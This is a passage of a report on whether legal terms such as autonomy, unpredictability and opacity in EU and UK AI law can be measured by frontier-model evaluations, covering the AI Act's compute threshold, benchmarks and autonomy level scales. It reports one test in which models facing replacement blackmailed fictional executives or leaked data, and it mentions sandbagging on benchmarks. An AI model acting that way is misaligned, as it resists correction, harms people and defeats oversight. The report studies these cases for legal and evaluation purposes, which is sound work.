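# Can legal triggers such as unpredictability and autonomy be measured in frontier AI models?

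## The legal words, what they trigger, and how frontier models are tested

Artificial intelligence law consists of the statutes, court doctrine and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use AI systems. Most of it is general law on contracts, negligence and dangerous products, which lawyers now apply to AI. The rest is specific to AI and relies on a few properties that distinguish AI from older software. Lawyers use "unpredictability" to mean that a system's developers often cannot predict its outputs, "opacity" to mean that it can be hard for anyone to find out how the system produced them, and "autonomy" to mean that the system may act without a person directing each step. These terms appear in EU policy papers and legislation, in UK government policy, and in a July 2026 statement on how English law deals with harm from AI.

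In a separate field, companies, public institutes and academics test the most capable models. They measure how long a task a model can finish alone, how much its answers vary, and how far its internal workings explain its outputs. Some of these measurements have the same names as the legal terms, but they don't necessarily measure the same things. Whether they do depends partly on the term's purpose in the legal text.

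### Four jobs for a legal trigger

A legal trigger is a fact or property that, once established, makes a legal rule or consequence apply. In many countries, for example, turning eighteen triggers the right to vote. Properties of AI systems can also be triggers, and they can play four distinct roles.

A trigger can bring a system within a law's scope. If a company's product meets the definition of an "AI system" in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the company has to find out what the Act requires of it; otherwise it can ignore the Act. The company needs a yes-or-no answer before it sells the product.

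A trigger can also impose heavier duties on people whom the law already covers. The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, and general-purpose models partly by whether the computation used to train them exceeds a threshold, which the next section examines. A system's behaviour could also be a trigger. In its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission considered requiring a new risk assessment when a self-learning product drifts away from the use its manufacturer first assessed and the drift affects safety.

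Whoever sues normally has to prove the case, but a rule can relieve them of part of that burden when the technology makes proof unreasonably hard. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this through a presumption, discussed below with opacity. English judges have more flexible ways to achieve something similar. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, a law firm's note on the draft of the July 2026 statement, mentions that courts may shift the burden on particular factual issues where the evidence has gaps. The relevant fact in such a case is the difficulty one claimant faces in proving what happened in one event, which is much narrower than a general property of a model.

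Finally, a property can be one of several factors a judge weighs in deciding who is liable, without any threshold. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* describes a system's level of autonomy as relevant, under English law, to whether its developer is liable for harm the system causes.

One word can serve several of these purposes, sometimes within a single statute, and evidence that is ample for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, a company's pre-release test may be enough to decide how much oversight to build in, but a judge examining an accident needs to know how the system was configured that day, what permissions it had, and who, if anyone, was watching it.

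### Opacity, unpredictability and autonomy in EU texts

Later texts rework a list from the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation paper that preceded any EU statute on AI. The list names four characteristics of many AI technologies: opacity (the "black box" effect), complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour. The Commission was concerned that existing law, which applied in full, might fail in practice, and did not offer the list as a definition of AI. For example, someone who suspects that a system rejected their job application because of their ethnic origin can rely on discrimination law, but has to show how the decision was made. Someone injured by a self-driving car has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between the two.

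The Commission also suggested different remedies for different words. For opacity, it suggested transparency requirements. For autonomous behaviour that changes a product during its life, it suggested a new risk assessment and human oversight. It asked for views on adapting the burden of proof because of complexity. It suggested no remedy for unpredictability by name, perhaps because, in the companion report on safety and liability, it treated unpredictability largely as a result of other things: the quantity of data, the reliance on algorithms and the opacity of the decision-making all make a product's behaviour harder to predict. So even where the Commission listed the four words together, it did not regard them as independent.

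Of the four, only autonomy appears in the AI Act's definition. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment. It pursues stated or unstated objectives and works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or digital environments. *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with capabilities to operate without human intervention. The definition doesn't mention opacity or unpredictability, so a trained model would still be an AI system even if its developer could predict every output.

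The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, added prohibited practices and widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, writes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the main changes are to deadlines and supervision and that the risk-based approach remains intact. None of the main changes in these summaries concerns the definition of an AI system, which this report gives in its 2024 wording.

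The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the definition as requiring very little autonomy. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Both a chatbot that answers one question and stops and an agent that works through the night therefore meet the requirement. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. The guidelines distinguish AI from ordinary software by its capability to infer, which the Commission calls indispensable.

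When deciding whether the Act covers a product, autonomy is easy to establish for anything built on a modern language model, and a benchmark score would add nothing. Because the definition uses the word "designed", a provider can also answer from the product's design without testing its behavior. But later in its guidelines, the European Commission calls the *level* of autonomy an important consideration when a provider chooses human oversight and other measures against risk, and it gives no scale for measuring that level. The guidelines also aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission itself warns against applying the definition mechanically.

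### The UK's route to a single word

The UK government took a different approach in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, defining AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, because of the problems they cause. Adaptivity means that systems learn patterns from data, once or continually, and often learn to make kinds of inference that their programmers did not envisage. This makes it hard to explain the logic of an outcome. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Together, the two characteristics make outputs difficult to explain, predict or control. The white paper thus treats unpredictability and opacity as effects of adaptivity and autonomy.

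The threshold for autonomy was again low. One of the government's examples is a text-to-image generator, which counts as autonomous because it makes a picture from a short prompt with no further oversight from the user. The government saw no need for a rigid legal definition because it was not proposing blanket rules for particular technologies. It left existing regulators to interpret the two characteristics in their own fields, at first without a statutory duty to do so.

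The Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes autonomy in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a system's ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo chose its own moves but could not pick up the stones, so a person placed them. Whether it was highly autonomous depends on whether one looks at its decisions or at the whole activity. The same doubt arises over a present-day system that drafts a payment and waits for an employee to send it.

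The most compressed definition is the latest. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, academics and other experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for harm that nobody intended AI to cause. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". As Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) sets it out, autonomy here captures:

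- an unpredictable relationship between input and output;
- opacity of reasoning;
- a limited ability on the part of a user to control output.

The definition is deliberately technology-neutral. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* confirms that the phrase "technology that is autonomous" carried over from the January 2026 draft. The draft went further and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explained that an "autonomous" entity can generate outputs that nobody has determined or programmed in advance. Bristows reports that the Taskforce had also considered basing its analysis on adaptability, but dropped the idea because any legal issue adaptability raised would already arise from autonomy.

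This is a different notion from independence of people. Take a language model whose every output a lawyer reads and corrects before it goes anywhere. In the draft's sense it is autonomous, since nobody fixed its outputs beforehand. Now take a script that moves files every night by a fixed rule, and that no one has looked at for three years. It runs without human involvement, but someone programmed all of it in advance, so in the draft's sense it isn't autonomous at all. (The AI Act would leave the script out too, though for want of inference.)

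The Taskforce's arrangement also differs from the European one. In 2020 the Commission listed opacity, unpredictability and partial autonomy as separate items, as do the private-law scholars Lim and Morgan in their list of what makes AI troublesome. According to most accounts, the Taskforce's definition treats unpredictability and opacity as parts of autonomy. One such account is *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Tom Whittaker, who sat in the expert group that supported the drafting. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* instead describes the three features as difficulties that derive primarily from the autonomous nature of AI.

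The difference between these readings would matter for measuring autonomy. If unpredictability is a component of autonomy, evidence that a system's outputs hardly vary counts directly against calling it autonomous. If unpredictability is only a frequent consequence, the same evidence shows that the system is easier to manage, but no less autonomous. The component reading has better support, given Whittaker's part in the work and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's finding that the draft set out the three features as an elaboration of the word. Neither reading specifies how much weight each feature carries, so a system that is opaque and hard to control but quite predictable could count as autonomous or not.

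The statement does not bind courts, although Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. The definition sets out what the legal analysis covers, and a judge could decide an AI case without settling whether the product met the definition. Few such cases have reached the courts. Whittaker lists data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities among the statement's exclusions.

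The table compares these uses. None of the texts explicitly assigns the burden of proof, so the last column applies the ordinary rules.

| Instrument | Word | Job | Who would have to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, white paper, 2020 | Opacity, complexity, unpredictability, partially autonomous behaviour | Reasons for reform; complexity as a possible ground for changing the burden of proof | Nobody yet; under such a rule, probably the injured person |
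| UK government, white paper, 2023 | Adaptivity, autonomy | Scope, as guidance to regulators | Each regulator in its own field |
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | "Varying levels of autonomy" | Scope | The provider, then an authority or court if it disagrees |
| European Commission, guidelines, 2025 | Level of autonomy | Duties: how much human oversight to build in | The provider |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, statement, 2026 | Autonomy, including unpredictability, opacity and limited user control | Scope of the statement; weight in deciding who is liable | The claimant, before a court |

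The last column matters in practice because a provider can run any test on its own model, but an injured person may have no access to the evidence, as the European Commission pointed out in 2020. That person will often depend on records that the other side chose to keep. A claimant can make little use of a measurement that only the developer can carry out, unless someone can compel disclosure.

### How evaluators test frontier models

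A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The term overlaps with what the Law Commission calls a foundation model, which is a large model, made by one of a small number of developers, that other companies train further or build into their own products. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network produces useful outputs, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The rule-based programs of the twentieth century, by contrast, followed instructions written by their authors and returned the same output for the same input. The word "model" means the trained network alone, while the "system" is the model together with its tools, instructions, permissions and users. Test results usually carry a model's name, but Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines a system, and this mismatch causes many of the difficulties discussed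 later.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text. If the task is to plan and book a holiday, the Law Commission's example of a task for an AI agent, the scaffold passes the model's requests to a web browser, feeds the resulting pages back to the model, keeps a record of what has happened, and repeats this until the flights and hotel are booked. The scaffold also sets what the agent may do without asking, such as whether it can spend money. A better scaffold can let the same model succeed at a task it previously failed.

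In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out what a model can do at its best. They choose tasks with checkable answers, supply suitable tools and instructions, often allow several attempts, and count the successes. The effort to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. A success shows that the model has the ability under those conditions, but a failure may show only that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Anyone who argues from a low score that a model is incapable therefore has to show how hard the testers tried.

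Some tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The Law Commission describes one in which a developer placed 16 advanced models in a simulated company, gave them access to email and sensitive information, and then told them that the company would replace them or that its aims had changed. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, even when expressly instructed not to. Some behaved worse when told that the situation was real, so a model's conduct can depend on whether it has been told that it is in a test. A lawyer who wants to know how a product behaves with customers therefore cannot be sure how much weight to give a test result until someone has compared the two settings.

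An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that a model must complete by taking many actions with tools. Testers usually put the model and its scaffold in a closed computer environment, state a goal, and let it run. They then check the end state, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests or the right record is in the database. The score is the share of tasks that end in success. Because it depends on both the model and the scaffold, two published scores for one model can differ without either being wrong. In most of these benchmarks, nobody interrupts the agent, refuses it a permission or answers its questions. This suits a measurement of ability, but it makes the score a poor guide to how independently the agent would work inside a company.

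Interpretability research explains a model's outputs by examining its internal computations. It addresses the problem that the Law Commission calls opacity, which is that models are such complicated mathematical functions that even their developers struggle to know why they produced a given output. Researchers record the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as it should if their explanation is right. They alter the patterns because a pattern can accompany an output without helping to produce it. Asking the model to explain itself yields only another output, which may not match the computation that produced the first.

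## What makes a legal word measurable: the training-compute threshold as an example

Nobody designed the tests described above to decide whether a law applies. To use one for that, somebody must turn a legal word into a scoring procedure and decide which scores count. EU legislators have done this once for frontier models. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model with those capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission announced that its AI Office would enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

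Engineers and lawyers have argued over the training-compute threshold for years, so its strengths and faults are unusually well documented. However, it does not measure opacity, unpredictability or autonomy.

### From a word to a number

Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI have the same kind of problem and should borrow social scientists' method. The method starts from the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. Researchers narrow that to an explicit definition and tie the definition to observable indicators. Then they build an instrument, such as a scoring rule or instructions for human raters, and apply it to data to get measurements.

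Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. That concept is too broad to score directly, so the researcher picks particular groups, then particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal, and counts how many times those patterns occur in a text. Someone who knows nothing about software can still object that the list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the measuring instrument, which gives outsiders nothing they can easily dispute.

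A law that imposes a duty needs a further step, the cut-off, because the duty either applies or doesn't. For Article 51 the whole chain is:

- **Loose concept:** models so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale.
- **Definition:** capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)).
- **Indicator:** the cumulative amount of computation that went into training.
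- **Score:** a number of floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point.
- **Cut-off:** more than 10^25.

The cut-off can stop matching the definition, because "most advanced" refers to whichever models lead at the time, while 10^25 stays fixed until somebody changes it. The third paragraph of the European Commission's text of *Article 51* addresses this by making the Commission responsible for amending the thresholds as technology develops.

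### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. A tape measure gives nearly the same head circumference every time, so it is reliable, but head size is a poor measure of intelligence.

AI benchmarks often lack agreed definitions and evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical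 tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a difference between two models is just noise.

For the review, two experts independently answered set questions about each of 46 published papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Raters who had to judge how autonomous an AI agent is, with no agreed definition, might well agree less.

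There is no single test for validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence:

- Face validity: the measure looks reasonable to people who know the subject.
- Content validity: it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: it doesn't simply track something different. Some mathematics benchmarks have a problem here, because scores on them correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.
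- Predictive validity: it forecasts other facts that ought to go with the concept.
- Hypothesis validity: it confirms what researchers already know about the concept.
- Consequential validity: it takes account of what happens when people start using the measure.

They also insist that an instrument that works in one setting needs new evidence in another, and that the evidence should be stronger when the stakes are higher.

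### What a legal test needs as well

A researcher can publish a score with its margin of error, but a regulator has to act on the score and a company has to plan around it. To be practical, a legal cut-off should also catch few models that don't belong in the class and miss few that do.

Providers also need to know whether a duty will apply to them before it does. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, estimates that developers can be reasonably certain a model will cross the threshold shortly before the main training run, once they have committed the chips. Developers can't have a benchmark score at that stage because there is no model to test.

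The other side must be able to contest the result. Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Because the threshold is only a starting point, its errors are easier to tolerate than those of a rigid rule.

A third concern is gaming. A developer may be able to get a low score without making the model less capable. It could under-report its computation or split the work among several cloud companies. It could also make the model underperform on a benchmark on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

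Finally, the test has to be affordable. Large developers already track their computing carefully because it costs them so much. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

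### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate training compute. One works from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models activate only part of the network for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

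For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues used a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts and got 4.06 × 10^25 for the Llama model, so the short formula's result is only about 6% lower.

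The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of peak, which is within the usual range, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations and passed 10^25 in under three weeks.

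Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite put the largest difference at a factor of about two. Even a twofold difference wouldn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B, because half of 3.8 × 10^25 is still over the threshold. But doubling the 70-billion-parameter model's figure gives 1.26 × 10^25, which is also over the threshold, so whether its provider has to notify anyone could depend on the method. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). Here that would be 8.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

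The measurement is quite reliable once people agree on what to count, but agreeing on that is harder. Recital 111 of the Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would generally leave it out, because developers can reuse such data for many models and often can't trace how much computation it took to make. In another of their examples, a developer combines ten models, each of which took 10^25 operations, into one. Adding them up gives 10^26, while counting only the largest, as they recommend, gives 10^25. This tenfold difference comes from the definition, so more careful measurement can't settle it.

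### Why the count is only a loose guide to capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the threshold as a first filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, which doesn't require compute to be the same thing as capability. Compute correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. There is good evidence for the correlation at a general level. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute were better at predicting the next token, and compute also gives some indication of average performance over many tasks. But according to Erben and colleagues, it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

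Post-training, the further training that developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text, often to improve a particular skill, weakens the link between compute and capability. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used only about 2% of the original compute. Developers have also started to use more compute at this stage. For Llama 3.1 405B, supervised fine-tuning, which is one part of post-training, took perhaps 1% as much compute as the main training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step, post-training took about 20% of the compute budget. The legal count includes post-training, but an operation at this stage may add far more capability than one in the main run.

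Computation at the time of use is harder to count toward the threshold. A model can often do better on a hard question by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by trying many answers and picking the best, but neither changes its training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the threshold may miss this source of capability unless lawyers stretch the phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" quite far. He wrote when companies were reportedly disappointed by their largest training runs, but his point holds as long as some gains come from sources other than larger training runs. Caputo also expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because Article 51 gives regulators no other cut-off.

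Other critics object to the whole approach. The AI company Cohere argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees one-dimensional compute thresholds as a significant departure from technology neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour one technical method over another. Erben and colleagues accept that small models will keep catching up with older large ones, but they answer that the Commission can designate a dangerous small model individually, so the threshold only has to capture frontier models.

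Even for that purpose, they think 10^25 is too low. Their projections of how many models would exceed it between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to about 2,000, and they recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would exclude Llama 3.1 405B. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but revising it takes a political decision, and in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

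### Scoring capability directly

The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. Article 51(1)(a) already provides for "indicators and benchmarks", and the Joint Research Centre published a proposal for them in 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues take a basket of existing benchmarks and combine the results into one score. For their worked example they ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard expert-level questions), the most difficult level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and the formula was:

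score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each result enters the calculation as a fraction between 0 and 1. The cut-off is the score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose because the choice involves law and policy. The authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which scored 0.99. To save money, a provider could stop testing early if its model did badly on the cheaper tests. The regulator would review the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. That is frequent for legislation but probably necessary, because the authors already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval had become too easy for the best models. To counter sandbagging, providers would be forbidden to train on the test questions, and if the regulator got a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result would be used.

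Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, below this illustrative cut-off, although it is well above the compute threshold. The paper describes its data as a mock example, and a different reference model would change the outcome. Still, two reasonable indicators for one legal definition can evidently classify the same model differently. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last, behind much weaker models, because it repeatedly reached its token limit before answering. A regulator who relied on that score would have exempted a strong model because of a fault in the test.

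Removing any one of the four benchmarks barely changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). This is evidence that the ranking is reliable, but it doesn't settle whether the score captures the capabilities that matter for systemic risk, especially as the example leaves out the two agentic benchmarks in the proposed basket.

A companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, addresses the preliminary question of which models are "general-purpose". According to the abstract of *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, the method rates a model in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; concept formation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the four ratings, none of which is for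 autonomy, into a single measure of generality.

### Annex XIII and the "level of autonomy"

Autonomy does appear in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission must consider before it designates a model individually. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the annex in full.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Unit or test in the annex | Cut-off in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | A count | None |
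| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Tokens, as an example for size | None |
| (c) Training compute | Floating-point operations, or estimates of cost, time or energy | None (10^25 is in Article 51) |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or images | None | Refers to state-of-the-art thresholds without stating any |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including tasks done without extra training, adaptability, **level of autonomy** and scalability, and access to tools | None specified | None |
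| (f) Reach in the internal market | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000, which creates a presumption |
| (g) Registered end-users | A count | None |

"Level of autonomy" implies a scale, but the annex gives no unit, test or cut-off for it. One could measure autonomy by time horizon, the length of task that a model can finish alone, or by the number of steps it takes before a person has to approve one. A model could score high on one measure and low on the other. The annex lists autonomy under evaluations of a model's capabilities, which favours the time horizon. But the same item includes access to tools, which belong to the system around the model.

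The gap does limited harm as long as autonomy is only one factor in an overall assessment, because the Commission can weigh evidence without a number. But a provider can't work out beforehand how much its model's autonomy will count against it, and would have little basis for disputing the assessment. Research for the Commission hasn't filled the gap either. The European Commission (2025) published six external studies on general-purpose models, and none of their titles mentions autonomy. One of the studies is about reach, and it proposes the number of users as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

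### A checklist for other metrics

Anyone who offers a metric for autonomy, unpredictability or opacity should be able to answer the questions that the compute threshold has had to face:

1. Which legal rule is the metric for, and what does that rule decide?
2. What exact definition does the metric use, and is it the one in the rule?
3. Did the testers examine the model alone or the whole system, and under what conditions?
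4. Would another team get the same result, and is the likely error small compared with the distance to the cut-off?
5. What evidence connects the score to the concept, apart from the shared name?
6. Who chose the cut-off, and can people find out which side they are on before they have to act?
7. Can the other party check the result and argue against it?
8. Could a developer change the score without changing the property?
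9. Who pays for the test, and can they afford to repeat it when the technology changes?

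## Autonomy as independence from people: permissions, approvals and interruptions

Annex XIII asks the European Commission to consider a model's "level of autonomy" without giving a unit for it. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure autonomy, and their results are hard to compare because people use the word in at least four senses:

- **Independence:** the system acts without a person being involved at the time.
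- **Permission:** its developer, owner or user lets it act that way.
- **Ability:** it would succeed if people left it alone.
- **Open output:** it produces outputs that nobody fixed in advance.

Official texts mix these senses. Recital 12 of the AI Act covers independence and ability in one sentence. The Law Commission's definition is mainly about ability, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's is closest to open output. The technical literature mixes them too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. Most mention acting or planning, but one, from a 2023 OpenAI paper, requires that nobody specified the system's behaviour in advance.

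Each sense of autonomy needs its own evidence. Logs can show whether a person was involved in a particular action, and a system's settings show what it had permission to do. Ability has to be tested, and the next section covers the best-known test, which measures how long a task a model can finish alone.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Independence | Permission | Ability | Open output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
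| Thermostat | High: it runs for months with nobody watching | High, but only to switch the heating | One trivial task | None: a rule fixes every response |
| Chatbot without tools | Low: a person asks each question and decides what to do with the answer | None to act outside the conversation | Possibly high, but mostly unused | High |
| Coding agent whose user approves every step unread | High in substance, low on paper | Low: it must ask before each step | High | High |
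| The same agent with approvals switched off | High | High | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A thermostat is more independent of people than most AI products, yet nobody thinks it needs an AI law. So independence and permission can't be what makes AI legally special. Conversely, the AI Act covers chatbots, even though a chatbot does nothing until someone types and affects the world only through its reader.

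The two coding agents use the same model and differ only in a setting, so no test of the model could distinguish them, and they may behave almost identically in practice. A court might still care about the difference, because a user who approved each step could have refused and may have been careless not to.

Some users approve an agent's work without reading it, and this is a real problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers recorded clicks, eye movements and heart activity as well as results. Participants usually noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because their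 checks were too general or because they misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one participant described long exchanges in which the human mostly replied "yes", "no" or with a request to fix what had gone wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens at work, but it does show that a record of approvals is weak evidence that anyone evaluated the agent's work.

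Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", without whom the system can't proceed, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that neither arrangement guarantees that the person can intervene. The person may not understand the system or may trust it too much, and in high-frequency trading no human is fast enough to intervene.

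Evaluators can check whether approval is genuine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent whose approvals are a formality as more autonomous than its configuration indicates. The paper proposes checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. An evaluator can also insert harmless but wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Some of this evidence would be available after an accident. For example, if the log shows that someone approved a 200-line change after one second, a judge could conclude without an autonomy scale that they hadn't read it.

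### Why driving levels work in law

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is SAE J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which has six levels:

- **Level 0:** the driver does everything.
- **Level 1:** one automated function, such as steering, assists the driver.
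- **Level 2, "partial" automation:** the car combines several functions, but the driver must stay engaged.
- **Level 3:** the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving under specific conditions and needs no driver while they last.
- **Level 5:** the car does all the driving everywhere.

Regulators of autonomous vehicles have been able to use this scale because its levels depend on facts that can be stated in advance and checked later. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the levels as depending on how bounded the environment is, who performs the driving task, and who or what provides the fallback when the automation can't continue. A manufacturer can state before sale that a feature works on motorways in dry weather and that the driver is the fallback, so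 everyone knows who must be ready to take over. After a crash, a court can find out whether the car was on a motorway, whether it was raining, and whether the driver responded to a request to take over.

General-purpose agents usually have neither a bounded environment nor a named fallback. The same agent may edit a spreadsheet and then book train tickets, and its user can connect a new tool at any time. The person who started it may be asleep when it gets stuck, or may be unable to take over, because people often use agents for work they can't do themselves. Stopping isn't always safe either. A car can pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

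A business can supply the missing boundary and fallback by narrowing the agent's job. For example, the agent might handle only refunds below £50 and pass everything else to a named team. An autonomy level assigned to that agent could carry some legal weight, but it would apply to that deployment and provide little information about the underlying model.

### Level scales for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate each with the same agent and the same request for help understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy.

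| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for preferences; the user can comment or pause it |
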